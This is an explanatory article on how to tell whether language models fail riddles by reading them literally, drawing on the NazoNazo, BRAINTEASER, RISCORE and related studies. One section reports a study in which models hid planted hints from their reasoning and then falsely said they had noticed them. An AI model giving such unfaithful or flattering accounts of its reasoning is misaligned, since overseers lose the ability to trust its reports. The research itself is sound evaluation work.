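# Whether language models take riddles literally, and how to rule out a misread task

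## What a wrong answer to a riddle can mean

A riddle is a question whose obvious reading misleads and whose answer depends on another reading. Researchers test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with riddles because most riddles require little specialist knowledge and no long calculation. Success seems to depend on noticing that one has misunderstood the question. A wrong answer is harder to interpret. The model may have taken the riddle as an ordinary request for information and answered its surface meaning (a *literal reading*). It may have treated the question as a riddle (*recognition*) but failed to solve it. Or it may have solved the riddle but been marked wrong because of how its answer was formatted or scored.

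A Japanese example shows the difference. In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built the NazoNazo benchmark, a test for language models, from Japanese children's riddles. One riddle is about a samurai who ran away, and its answer is "temple". The character for "samurai", 侍, has 亻, which stands for a person, on the left and 寺, the character for a temple, on the right, so when the person runs away, the temple remains.

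Suppose that one solver takes the question to be about feudal history and answers "rōnin", the word for a samurai without a master. Another suspects wordplay, drops a syllable from the spoken word *samurai* and answers *samui*, "cold". A third gives the correct answer, "temple". Both hypothetical wrong answers would score zero, but they call for different remedies. A hint that the question is a riddle might help the first solver, but the second already suspected wordplay.

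### Insight problems

Psychologists class riddles of this kind as *insight problems*, which people solve by changing how they understand the problem rather than by working step by step from their first understanding. It is odd that people get stuck on such problems, because anyone who eventually solves a problem was competent to solve it from the start, as Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) point out in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*.

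Their explanation, known as representational change theory, builds on a proposal that Stellan Ohlsson published in 1992. Past experience shapes the solver's first picture of the problem. That picture brings to mind certain concepts, rules and methods, which determine the solutions the solver will consider. If none of those solutions works, the solver runs out of things to try and reaches an *impasse*, a feeling of not knowing what to do, during which visible work on the problem stops. More effort within the same picture does not help. A new picture brings other knowledge to mind and changes which solutions the solver will consider. If these include a short solution, the solver usually finishes quickly.

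Knoblich and colleagues describe two ways in which the picture can change. *Constraint relaxation* means dropping an assumption about what counts as a solution. Someone facing a locked door normally looks for a key because they assume the door should stay intact, but in an emergency it makes more sense to drop that assumption and look for an axe. *Chunk decomposition* means separating the parts of a familiar pattern that the eye automatically takes in as one unit.

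Experiments testing the theory used false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, which a solver must correct by moving one stick. IV = III + III becomes true when the upright stick moves from the left of the V to its right, giving VI. XI = III + III has the same solution, but the solver must slide one of the two sticks of the X to turn it into a V. The theory implies that the second puzzle is harder, because IV is a *loose* chunk, whose parts are numerals, whereas X is a *tight* one, made of two slanted lines that mean nothing alone. The theory also implies that puzzles are harder when solving them means breaking a broader constraint. Changing a number at will breaks a fairly narrow rule of school arithmetic. Turning a plus sign into an equals sign, so that III = III + III becomes III = III = III, breaks the much broader assumption that an equation states a calculation. Across four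 experiments, the results agreed with the predictions about which puzzles people would find hard.

The samurai riddle requires both kinds of change. The reader has to give up the assumption that the word refers to a man, attend to the written character instead, and then split it. The splitting is probably the easy part. In *Decomposing a Chunk into Its Elements and Reorganizing Them* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2017), 25 Chinese students did a nearly identical task. They had 15 seconds per character to remove a part so that another character was left, as when 仪 loses the same "person" part and becomes 义. They succeeded about 98% of the time when the part was a standard building block like this one, and did worse when it was a single stroke. These students knew they had to remove something, but a reader of the samurai riddle gets no such instruction. For anyone who knows the characters, the main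 difficulty is likely to be realising that the character has to be split.

Psychologists disagree about whether insight is a distinct process. *Real World Problem-Solving* summarises a long dispute in which one camp regards it as ordinary search through a large set of possibilities. *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2021) describes the evidence for a sudden change in how the solver sees the problem, the "aha!" moment, as inconclusive. Interpreting riddle scores requires only the weaker claim that the solver must replace the first reading, suddenly or otherwise, because it does not contain the answer.

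### Stumpers

In some riddles, the misleading first reading comes almost entirely from the reader. *Learning psychology from riddles* (Bar-Hillel, Noah and Frederick, 2018) studies *stumpers*, short stories that seem impossible, so that most people cannot think of any satisfying answer. In one, an accountant truthfully says that an attorney is the accountant's brother, but the attorney truthfully denies having brothers. Both statements are true because the accountant is a woman. In another, small, medium and large potato bags cost 5, 7 and 9 taka at a Bangladeshi market, while a single potato costs 10. The bags cost less than a potato because they are empty.

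Bar-Hillel and colleagues compare the reader to a director staging a script. The reader fills in details the text leaves open, and most readers fill them in alike. To check this, the researchers asked people to picture certain things without a riddle. Of those asked to imagine an accountant, 71% pictured a man. Similarly, 82% pictured a potato bag full of potatoes, whereas only 33% pictured a shopping bag with anything in it. The researchers also asked participants to write out their riddle from memory. In the second of two studies, 44 of the 58 people who recalled the potato riddle after missing its intended answer used words that implied full bags, a false assumption they had added themselves.

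Bar-Hillel's later collection, *Stumpers* (2021), describes the obstacle much as representational change theory does: the story evokes a scene that doesn't contain the solution, and the solver has to change the scene. A person stuck on the potato riddle at least knows that something is wrong, because the prices make no sense for full bags. But a runaway samurai is possible, so someone who reads that riddle literally can answer it and never notice a problem.

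### From the question to the score

A solver has to complete several steps after reading a riddle before its answer can be marked correct. The table lists each step with a hypothetical failure.

| Step | A failure at this step in the samurai riddle |
|---|---|
| Recognise the question as a riddle | The solver answers "rōnin" |
| Search for another reading | The solver tries puns on the sound of the word and never splits the character |
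| Accept the right candidate | The solver thinks of "temple", rejects it and answers "cold" |
| State the answer in the required form | The solver adds a reason, although the instructions forbid one |
| Have the answer scored correctly | The solver writes てら, "temple" in phonetic script, and the marking list contains only 寺 |

Every row ends in a score of zero. The steps can happen out of order, since a solver may find the second reading by chance and only then realize that the question was a riddle. A solver who remembers the riddle can skip the search, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the solver went through every step.

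The last two rows come from real practice. Mizumoto and colleagues told the models that any unnecessary explanation would make an answer incorrect, and that they must not include reasons, brackets or punctuation. Such rules make automatic scoring possible, but they also add a demand that has nothing to do with riddles. To score the answers, the team first graded people's answers by hand and built a list of acceptable variants, covering different Japanese scripts and verb endings. They accepted only one creative and unexpected answer, "light novel".

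Unexpected answers can be far more common than that. When Bar-Hillel and colleagues first tried the accountant riddle, 35% of respondents gave the intended solution and another 33% gave a different one that fitted the text, often that "brother" can mean a friend. A marker who accepted only the intended solution would have failed this second group, even though the wording allowed their answers. For the next study, the researchers added to the riddle that the two people have the same parents. The alternative solutions disappeared, 48% gave the intended answer, and the share of unacceptable answers rose from 6% to 26%.

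One way to find the cause of a failure is to examine each failed attempt. The *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, does this because scores show that a model failed but not why. It uses a second language model to read every low-scoring attempt and assign it one label from a fixed list. The label "Trivialized/Misframed" covers attempts that solve a different or easier problem than the one set, which is close to what a literal reader of a riddle does. Allowing only one label per attempt is a weakness for riddles, because a solver can go wrong at more than one step. The method also relies on the second model to infer a cause from what the first model wrote.

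A solver can also make the opposite error, a *false alarm*, by looking for a trick in a question that has none. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses an old riddle in which a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. The paper then changes one word, so that he leaves on Monday. The result is a *trick-removed riddle*, which looks like the original but can be read plainly, because Monday is three days after Friday. A solver who answers that Monday is the name of a horse has raised a false alarm. A test made up only of riddles cannot detect this habit and may reward it.

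### How researchers question a model

A *prompt* is the text a researcher gives a model. In *zero-shot* prompting, it contains the question and perhaps instructions, but no solved examples. *Few-shot* prompting puts a few solved examples before the question. These can show the model both what kind of question to expect and how to answer it, and the two kinds of help are easy to confuse. Similarly, Knoblich and colleagues expected that once a person had dropped a constraint or split a chunk to solve one problem, later problems that needed the same change would become easy.

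Researchers can also ask a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. *Reasoning models* have had extra training to do this at length, typically on worked examples and then on problems whose answers a program can check. The text a model writes while working towards its answer is its *reasoning trace*, or thought log. A trace is useful for studying riddles because it may contain a candidate that the final answer leaves out. If the correct answer appears in the trace but the model then gives a different, wrong one, the error is a *verification failure*, the third row of the table. A trace may not faithfully or completely reflect the computation that produced the answer, so Mizumoto and colleagues use traces as evidence of what a model considered and do not claim that traces reveal its internal workings.

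### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

A student can fail an exam out of anxiety despite knowing the material, or pass by cheating without knowing any of it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use these cases to introduce an old distinction from cognitive science. *Performance* is how well a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task. *Competence* is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily apply the distinction when a model succeeds, suspecting that it memorised the answers, but rarely when it fails.

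A system can fail a test of an ability it has, for several reasons. The test may make an unrelated demand, as the ban on punctuation does. The system may have too little room to work out the answer, like a student who cannot do a sum in her head but can do it easily with pen and paper. Or one process may interfere with another, as when a bilingual child makes mistakes on a vocabulary test because words from the other language come to mind.

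*Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". A model that takes the samurai riddle for a history question has not tried to solve a riddle, so its failure is little evidence of whether it could. But recognising a riddle without being told is itself an ability, and a researcher measuring that ability should count the literal answer as a failure.

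The distinction can also be abused, because one can always say that a failing model had the ability and something got in the way. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sets a reasonable condition for saying that a model may have an ability despite failing, which is that some plausible explanation must account for the failure better than a lack of the ability would. Letter-counting errors meet this condition. Models receive text in units called tokens, so "strawberry" may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", and a miscount is then more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. The samurai riddle may raise the same difficulty, because a model that works from text receives a code for 侍, not a picture of it, and can know about the "person" part only from what it has learned about the character. Such an explanation is useful when a researcher can test it, for instance by spelling out the character's parts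 in the prompt and seeing whether the answers improve.

Correct answers need the same scrutiny as wrong ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that passing one test does not establish a capacity. Comparisons with people can also be unfair when the human participants get instructions and practice trials but the models answer zero-shot.

In psychology, a test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. Consistent scores don't guarantee it. A riddle benchmark could return identical scores on every run, but if half of its zeros went to answers with a forbidden full stop, it would still largely test whether models follow punctuation instructions.

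## Telling the model that the question is a riddle

If a model fails riddles because it doesn't recognise them as riddles, telling it should help. An *explicit framing test* checks this by comparing a model's scores on the same items with and without a statement that they are riddles. If the statement raises the score, the model had probably been failing to recognise riddles that it could solve. If the score stays the same, either the model recognised the riddles without help or recognising them was not enough.

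Mizumoto and colleagues collected data close to both conditions of such a test. The prompt in their main study identified every question as a riddle, while in an earlier pilot the models saw only the riddle itself. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison, but their results limit how much literal reading could explain.

### How NazoNazo works

*Nazonazo* is the Japanese word for a riddle of this kind. The benchmark has 201 of them from a public website, and most depend on Japanese wordplay. Mizumoto and colleagues mention puns, split characters, instructions hidden inside words, idioms, and numbers read as syllables. They did not label the items by type, so the scores can't be used to tell which kinds of riddle were hardest for the models.

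To measure how well people do, the team recruited 126 adults through Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site. They divided 120 of the riddles into six sets of 20 and gave each set to 21 people. On average, people solved 52.9% of their riddles (95% confidence interval 46.6% to 59.2%).

The team then tested 38 models from 2023 to 2025, with one attempt per riddle and no solved examples. Where the provider allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. They left models that could search the web out of the main results, because looking up an answer is different from working it out. On the 120 riddles that people had tried, reasoning models averaged 17.6% and the others 7.6%. Performance varied a lot between models, and GPT-5 fell within the human range. The paper first appeared in September 2025, and its January 2026 revision, *Japanese Children's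 Riddles as a Benchmark for Machine Insight and Metacognition* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), gives the same averages. These averages describe an earlier generation of models, so they are more useful for studying why models fail riddles than for judging what models can do now.

The main prompt is in Japanese and begins with an instruction to answer "the following nazonazo". The rest specifies the form of the answer, which must contain no explanation or punctuation and must match the grammar of the question. For example, a "Why?" question needs an answer beginning "Because".

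### Could the models have missed the riddles?

In the first version of the paper, Mizumoto and colleagues ask whether the models might fail only because they do not notice that the questions are riddles. They give three reasons to think otherwise: the prompt contains the word *nazonazo*, the riddles have no answer when read literally, and no reasoning trace showed a model failing because it read a riddle literally.

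The wording of the prompt is the best of these arguments, because all the models in the main study were told that the question was a riddle. If literal reading caused the low scores, the models must have treated the question as an ordinary one anyway. This may have happened with some of the weaker models, since a word in a prompt does not always affect the answer, and the formatting rules take up far more of this prompt than the word "riddle" does. It is less likely to have happened with the strong reasoning models. But because the prompt includes that word, the main scores can't show whether models recognise riddles unaided.

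The argument that a literal reading yields no answer is weaker. It works for riddles whose surface meaning is absurd or contradictory, but not for ones like the samurai riddle, which have a sensible literal answer. Asking people to treat the 201 riddles as ordinary questions would show how many have such an answer. Even if a riddle is absurd, a model can still answer it literally, because the prompt requires an answer. The model would have to notice that its answer was bad, and Mizumoto and colleagues can't easily assume that it would, because one of their central findings is that models are poor at judging their own candidate answers.

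The traces are more direct evidence, but their value depends on how many the team read and how systematically. Mizumoto and colleagues describe their analysis in the first version as mainly qualitative, with no full coding scheme registered in advance and no measure of agreement between annotators. A small sample can also miss a rare cause. If literal reading caused 5% of failures, someone who read 20 randomly chosen failed traces would have a 36% chance of finding no example. Reading about 60 would bring that chance below 5%. Some models also produced no usable traces, and literal reading could be more common among them.

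Mizumoto and colleagues also report that models generally recognised the items as riddles without being told in the prompt. If so, models would rarely read them literally even without a label. But the main prompt labels the items as riddles in its first sentence, so only answers to a prompt without that label could support the claim.

### The pilot without a label

In a pilot before the main study, the team entered each of the 120 riddles into three models by hand, one at a time, with no instructions and no label saying that the question was a riddle.

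| Model | Riddles solved out of 120 | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 24 | 20.0% | 13.3% to 28.3% |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 32 | 26.7% | 19.0% to 35.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 25 | 20.8% | 14.0% to 29.2% |

These models did not take every riddle literally. A literal answer will rarely match the intended one, so GPT-4o must have found the second reading for most of the 24 riddles it solved, unless it had memorized the answers in training. Mizumoto and colleagues acknowledge that some riddles may have leaked into training data because they are on a public website.

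GPT-4o scored 20.0% without a label in the pilot, whereas non-reasoning models averaged 7.6% with one in the main results. This difference doesn't show that the label did harm. The average covers many models, and GPT-4o may be better than most of them. The two studies also differed in several other ways.

The pilot had no output rules, so GPT-4o could write out some reasoning before it answered, which often helps. The main prompt limited the output to the answer. This leaves a non-reasoning model almost no room to work anything out, while a reasoning model can still reason before it answers.

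The scoring differed too. The team graded the pilot answers by hand, whereas the main study matched answers automatically against the list of acceptable variants. A human grader could accept a full sentence containing the right word, but automatic matching might reject it. Hand grading and the lack of output rules probably favoured the pilot, while the label should have favoured the main study, so the difference between their scores combines all these effects.

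A cleaner comparison would use scores with the label for the same three models on the same 120 riddles. The text of the paper does not give these scores, although the team has put its data in a public repository. The closest match in the text is DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later release of R1, which solved 22.9% of all 201 riddles with the label. R1 solved 20.8% of the 120 without it. The difference is 2.1 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points in either direction if the two results are treated as separate samples, so the label could have helped considerably, had no effect or done some harm.

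A proper framing test would take only 240 short queries per model, two for each of 120 riddles. Mizumoto and colleagues plan to run later versions of the benchmark in four ways: with direct answers, with reasoning in Japanese, with reasoning in English and with web search, but none of these is defined by leaving out the label.

### What the difference between two scores means

Suppose that someone does run a model on the same riddles with and without the label, and changes nothing else. Let *r* be the share of riddles that the model recognises without the label, and let *s* be the share that it solves once it has recognised them. Assume that literal answers never score. Then:

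unlabelled accuracy = *r* × *s*

If the label makes the model recognise every riddle, *r* becomes 1, so:

labelled accuracy = *s*

Dividing unlabelled accuracy by labelled accuracy therefore gives *r*. Take an invented model that solves 20% of riddles without the label and 26% with it. Its recognition rate is 20/26, or about 0.77. Out of 100 riddles, the results would look roughly like this:

| | Can solve once recognised | Cannot solve even then | Total |
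|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised without the label | 20 | 57 | 77 |
| Read literally without the label | 6 | 17 | 23 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The model read 23 riddles literally and failed all of them, but it would have failed 17 of those even if it had recognised them as riddles. Misreading therefore explains only 6 of its 80 failures.

The count of six is more reliable than the recognition rate of 0.77. The count is the number of riddles that the model solved only with the label, whichever ones those were. The rate also depends on the assumption that the riddles the model fails to recognise are no harder than those it recognises. If they are harder, the true rate is below 0.77, although the count is still six.

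This reasoning also applies to NazoNazo's main results, even without matching unlabelled scores. With the label in the prompt, the reasoning models failed an average of 82.4% of the 120 riddles. If the label made them recognise the riddles, literal reading explains neither those failures nor the 35-point gap between the models and people. Removing the label could lead to more failures, but it wouldn't change why the models failed when the label was present.

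Hard riddles are a poor way to measure recognition. If a model fails to recognise half of the riddles in a test and solves 17.6% of the rest, literal reading lowers its score by only 8.8 points. If it could solve 90% of the rest, literal reading would lower its score by 45 points. A researcher who mainly wants to measure recognition should therefore choose riddles that the model can usually solve when it recognises them.

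All of this assumes that the label changes only recognition. But the word *nazonazo* may well also suggest where to look for the answer, because it names a genre full of puns and other wordplay. It might also help a model recall a riddle it saw in training. In either case *s* would rise along with *r*, and the difference between the scores would exaggerate the role of literal reading. The label could also lower *s* if it led the model to reject a correct answer as too obvious for a riddle. If the model sometimes ignored the label, the difference would be too small, because some literal readings would remain in the labelled condition.

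Multiple-choice riddles need a further correction, because a literal reader can pick the right option by luck. If literal readers did so 10% of the time, the invented model's scores of 20% and 26% would imply a recognition rate of about 0.63 instead of 0.77.

### How many riddles the test needs

A framing test on 120 riddles can easily miss a real effect. Suppose a model solves 24 riddles without the label, and adding the label turns 12 wrong answers into right ones and 4 right answers into wrong ones. The model now solves 32 riddles. Its score has risen by a third, from 20% to 26.7%, but the increase could still be due to chance.

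An exact McNemar test can check whether the label had an effect. It leaves out the 104 riddles with the same result under both prompts. If the label had no effect, each of the other 16 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. Sixteen tosses can come out in 65,536 ways, and 2,517 of those contain four losses or fewer. Doubling that number to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives a probability of 5,034/65,536, or about 0.077, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Mizumoto and colleagues plan to use this test to compare two models on the same small set of riddles.

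With all 201 riddles, the same proportions would give about 20 gains and 7 losses, and the probability would fall to about 0.019. Testing several models would also help, provided the analysis accounts for some riddles being hard for all of them. With a single model and 120 riddles, a non-significant result is weak evidence that the label has no effect.

### Definitions, hints and engineered prompts

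Researchers tested ways of describing riddles to models before NazoNazo existed. BRAINTEASER is a multiple-choice benchmark of puzzles that go against default assumptions. In one, a boat overturns and all four men in it sink to the bottom of the lake, yet "not a single man got wet". The answer is that all four were married. The benchmark was the basis of a 2024 competition, and *uTeBC-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 9* (Sadeghi, Abaskohi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024), a paper on one of the entries, compared three descriptions of the task.

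All three descriptions define a riddle as something "intentionally phrased so as to require ingenuity". The shortest stops there. A longer one adds that riddles may exploit default assumptions and social biases, and that another perspective may help. The longest lists eleven points to watch for, including misdirection, double meanings and stereotypes about which jobs men and women do. The team tried each description with four ways of getting an answer from GPT-3.5, with these results in per cent:

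| How GPT-3.5 had to work | Definition only | Short hints | Eleven points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 72.5 | 72.5 | 75 |
| Think step by step | 70 | 70 | 72.5 |
| Follow steps listed in the prompt | 57.5 | 60 | 62.5 |
| Do one step per prompt | 67.5 | 65 | 62.5 |

The differences are tiny. The test set has 120 questions, 40 original puzzles and two rewritten versions of each, and these scores appear to cover only the originals. If so, 2.5 points is one puzzle, and no description changed the result by more than two puzzles. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that hints consistently helped, but when GPT-3.5 did one step per prompt, its score fell as the hints grew longer. They suspect that long prompts weaken performance.

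Even the shortest description includes a definition of a riddle, so GPT-3.5 never had to recognise the puzzles as riddles unaided. The experiment measured the effect of extra advice on a model that had already been told the question was a riddle. A version without the definition would have been a fairly sensitive test of recognition, because GPT-3.5 could solve most of the puzzles. When the team added three solved puzzles similar to the one in question and had GPT-3.5 answer directly, it scored 85% with each of the three descriptions.

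BRAINTEASER is now too easy for this purpose, because GPT-4's scores leave almost no room for a better description to improve them. In the same entry, GPT-4 reached 97.5% on the original puzzles with the eleven-point description and an instruction to think step by step. Bai, Cao and colleagues later developed metacognitive prompting, which is meant to help a model plan, monitor and reflect on its own reasoning. Mizumoto and colleagues credit it with raising GPT-4's score above 98%.

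SimpleBench, another multiple-choice benchmark, has over 200 questions covering space and time, social situations and "linguistic adversarial robustness" (trick questions). Its developers also tried a prompt engineered to raise scores on the benchmark. This is a poor substitute for a framing test because such a prompt can warn of tricks, encourage more careful reasoning and clarify the answer format all at once. A higher score would therefore not show that the model had been failing to recognise the tricks.

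Models now also score about as well as people on these questions. The human baseline on SimpleBench is 83.7%, from only nine people, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The developers used to state on the benchmark's website that people outperformed every model tested, but they had crossed this out by 21 November 2026.

### What a warning costs

A warning that helps with riddles can cause false alarms on other tasks. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) measured a related effect by giving 11 models multiple-choice exam questions with planted hints that all pointed to a wrong answer. One kind of hint was a remark that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B.

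With an ordinary instruction to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate was almost the same, 21.8%, when Mehta told them that someone was monitoring their reasoning. When Mehta told them to "carefully check the question for any hints" and similar material, and to state what they noticed, they mentioned the hint every time. But in 220 further trials with the same instruction and no hint in the question, the models still appeared to report one 68.2% of the time.

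The real rate of false alarms may be lower. Mehta identified reports by searching the responses for words and phrases such as "hint", "notice" and "observe", so a model that wrote "I notice no hints here" could count as having reported a hint. Someone would have to read the responses to find out how often this happened.

The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 points and made the models 23.7 points more likely to choose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Much of the lost accuracy therefore probably came from the instruction drawing attention to real hints, rather than from the models imagining hints that were not there. A planted hint is different from the second meaning of a riddle, so these figures do not predict what a riddle label would do. But they are a good reason to doubt that telling a model to look for something affects only whether the model notices it.

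Asking the model afterwards whether it recognised a riddle can't affect the answer it has already given, but the question may prompt it to say "yes". Mehta's follow-up question, "Did you notice any hints?", suggests that there was something to notice. After trials with the ordinary instruction, the model said in 99.4% of follow-up replies that it had noticed the hint, although most of the original responses had not mentioned it. A model might agree just as readily that it had recognised a riddle, so its "yes" would mean little unless it also answered "no" after ordinary questions.

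Whether a warning is worth giving depends on how common riddles are. Suppose a warning raises accuracy by 6 points on riddles and lowers it by 2 points on ordinary questions. The effects cancel out when one question in four is a riddle. Riddles are surely much rarer than that in everyday use, so a warning on every question would cause more errors than it prevented.

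## Showing the model solved riddles

A label only identifies a question as a riddle, but solved examples may also show the model a way to solve it. After seeing the samurai riddle with its answer, "temple", a model might learn only to expect a trick, or it might learn to try splitting characters. Either could raise its score, so a gain from examples is weaker evidence than a gain from a label that the model had been taking riddles literally.

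### Recognising a task and learning it

Language models can get better at a task from examples in the prompt, without further training, which is called in-context learning. Early experiments on it used tasks much simpler than riddles, such as judging whether a film review is positive. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models 16 examples each and replaced the correct labels with random ones. For most models, accuracy fell by no more than 5 points. Models did better even with examples whose labels were always wrong than with no examples.

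The other parts of the examples mattered more. In three of the four set-ups tested, replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. The models seem to have used the examples mainly to identify the kind of text and answer the task involved.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two abilities. *Task recognition* means identifying a familiar task from the examples and relying on what the model learned in training. *Task learning* means learning a new link between questions and answers from the examples. To measure recognition, they gave the examples random labels, so the model could not learn such a link from them. To measure learning, they removed the instructions and replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary numbers, so the model could get the link only from the examples.

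Across 16 sets of classification tasks, recognition scores stayed roughly flat as models grew or received more examples. One of the smallest models, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. Learning scores rose with model size and the number of examples. In the largest models, they exceeded recognition scores with more than 16 examples.

Pan and colleagues also found, however, that random labels harm larger models more, and most of the earlier experiments had used fairly small ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) tested whether a model recognizes a task from a single example, for instance, whether Germany paired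 with Berlin brings up the word "capital" in the model. The tests succeeded on only some datasets.

The figures from these experiments don't carry over to riddles, which have no short list of possible labels, or to current models, which are much better at following instructions. But if examples only help a model recognize the task, almost any riddles should work and a few should be enough, whereas if they teach it a method, it should matter which riddles the researcher chooses.

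### The few-shot study on NazoNazo

In a supplementary study, Mizumoto and colleagues gave four models few-shot prompts whose examples included the reasoning that connects each riddle to its answer. Accuracy rose in all four models, but the rise was statistically significant in only two, and not in the best model. They conclude that the models already recognised the questions as riddles, but that recognition was not enough to solve them.

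The second part of this conclusion is well supported, but mainly by the low scores in the main study, where the prompt already contained the label. The few-shot study adds little support for the first part. A solved riddle strongly suggests that another is coming, so if a weaker model had been ignoring the label, the examples could have made it recognise the riddles. Its score would then have risen just as if it had learned a method.

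The examples may also have helped with the answer format, because a model can copy a format more easily than follow a list of rules. This would raise the score without making the model better at riddles.

The examples may also have revealed some of the tricks. Mizumoto and colleagues stress that their main prompt did not tell models which features of a riddle to use, so a model had to work out the structure itself. An example that explains how 侍 becomes 寺 removes part of that work for every other riddle about a split character. A score with such examples therefore measures performance on an easier task than the main score does.

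The best model's result may mean that it already knew what the examples could teach, which would fit the paper's conclusion, or that the test was too small to detect a modest gain. If examples changed 20 of the 201 answers from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, accuracy would rise by 5 points, but an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.10, which is not significant.

The improvement in all four models suggests a general effect but isn't strong evidence of one. If each model were equally likely to improve or get worse, independently of the others, all four would improve one time in 16. But the results weren't independent, because the study used a single set of examples, and a lucky choice of examples could have helped every model.

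### Answers, explanations and rebuilt riddles

To find out whether the reasoning in the examples matters, a researcher has to compare examples that include it with examples that give only answers. *RISCORE* (Panagiotopoulos, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with five open-weight models on BRAINTEASER, the multiple-choice benchmark that includes the riddle about the married men in the boat. The researchers had ChatGPT write the reasoning and then corrected it by hand.

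RISCORE also tested a new kind of example, a riddle *rebuilt* with the same trick in a new setting. One BRAINTEASER puzzle describes a man who shaves every day yet keeps his beard long, because he is a barber who shaves other people. A riddle about a tree's "beard" has similar wording but a different trick. The puzzle "Tom attends class every day but doesn't do any homework" has the same trick as the barber puzzle, since Tom is the teacher. RISCORE pairs each riddle with its rebuilt version, so a set of four examples contains two riddles and their two rebuilt versions.

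The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five models. "Similar" riddles are those closest in meaning to the test riddle, as measured by a language model. People wrote the rebuilt riddles in these tests.

| Examples in the prompt | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random riddles with answers | 63.7 | 64.5 | 63.8 |
| Random riddles with answers and explanations | 61.8 | 60.6 | 63.7 |
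| Random riddles and their rebuilt partners | 62.8 | 63.8 | 62.2 |
| Similar riddles with answers | 66.7 | 65.7 | 68.0 |
| Similar riddles and their rebuilt partners | 67.5 | 69.8 | 69.8 |

With no examples and an instruction to think step by step, the models averaged 56.3%. Adding two random riddles with explanations raised the average by 5.5 points, and eight raised it by only about 2 points more. Without explanations, eight random riddles were no better than two. We would expect roughly this pattern if random examples mainly help models recognize the task, including its answer format. Much of the gain came from one small model, Qwen2-7B, which rose from 45.8% to 60.8% with two explained examples. Llama3-8B did not improve with the same two.

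On average, models did slightly worse when the solved examples included explanations than when they included only answers, whatever the number of examples. These were models from 2023 and 2024 choosing between given options, so explanations could still have helped in NazoNazo. But given this result, one can't assume the reasoning was the useful part of the NazoNazo examples.

Scores were 1 to 4 points higher with example riddles similar to the test riddle than with random ones. A random riddle shows just as clearly that the task is to solve riddles, so recognizing the task is unlikely to explain this extra gain. The similar riddles may have shared a trick, or even an answer, with the test riddle.

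The rebuilt riddles helped only when the original examples were similar to the test riddle. With random examples, they slightly lowered the average. This makes sense if they help by making a particular trick clearer. Repeating a trick is useful when the test riddle needs it, but otherwise the repeat takes the place of an example that could have shown a different trick.

Panagiotopoulos and colleagues also had language models write the rebuilt riddles, and tested these on RiddleSense, another multiple-choice collection. They report that this method consistently did better than using eight similar riddles, but their figures are more mixed. When the largest model, Llama3-70B, wrote both the riddles and the wrong options, the method did better with two of the five models, worse with two and the same with one.

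Results for individual models also varied a lot with the examples used. With random riddles and rebuilt partners on BRAINTEASER, Mistral-7B scored 51.7% with four examples but 40.0% with eight, a loss of about 14 questions out of 120. This is a good reason not to rely on a single set of examples.

### Riddles in seven Indian languages

Multiple-choice riddles are easier in one respect, because the intended answer is always among the options. In *The Riddle of Reflection*, P M, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had models produce their own answers to 96 traditional riddles in each of seven languages: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu. They compared seven prompting strategies: zero-shot prompting, and prompting with two or four random, similar or rebuilt examples. Native speakers chose the rebuilt riddles from a large number that Gemini models had written.

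One Hindi riddle asks where there are roads without cars, forests without trees and cities without houses. The answer is a map. A rebuilt version asks what contains lifeless people, space that nobody can measure and time that stands still, and its answer is a photograph.

Examples made little difference to the average of the five models. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the seven languages.

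| Examples in the prompt | All five models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mistral Saba |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 41.5 | 15.3 |
| Four random riddles | 23.2 | 42.1 | 19.8 |
| Four similar riddles | 21.6 | 36.6 | 18.5 |
| Four rebuilt riddles | 22.4 | 38.4 | 19.6 |

Mistral Saba gained 3 to 5 points from each kind of example, and random riddles helped as much as the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, gained almost nothing from random riddles and did worse with similar ones, solving 246 of the 672 riddles instead of 279. It may have reused a trick or an answer from a riddle that was similar only in wording.

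The small effect of rebuilt riddles is more surprising. P M and colleagues appear to have used rebuilt versions of the test riddle itself, so the examples contained the pattern the models needed. If the models had lacked only that pattern, the examples should have helped a lot.

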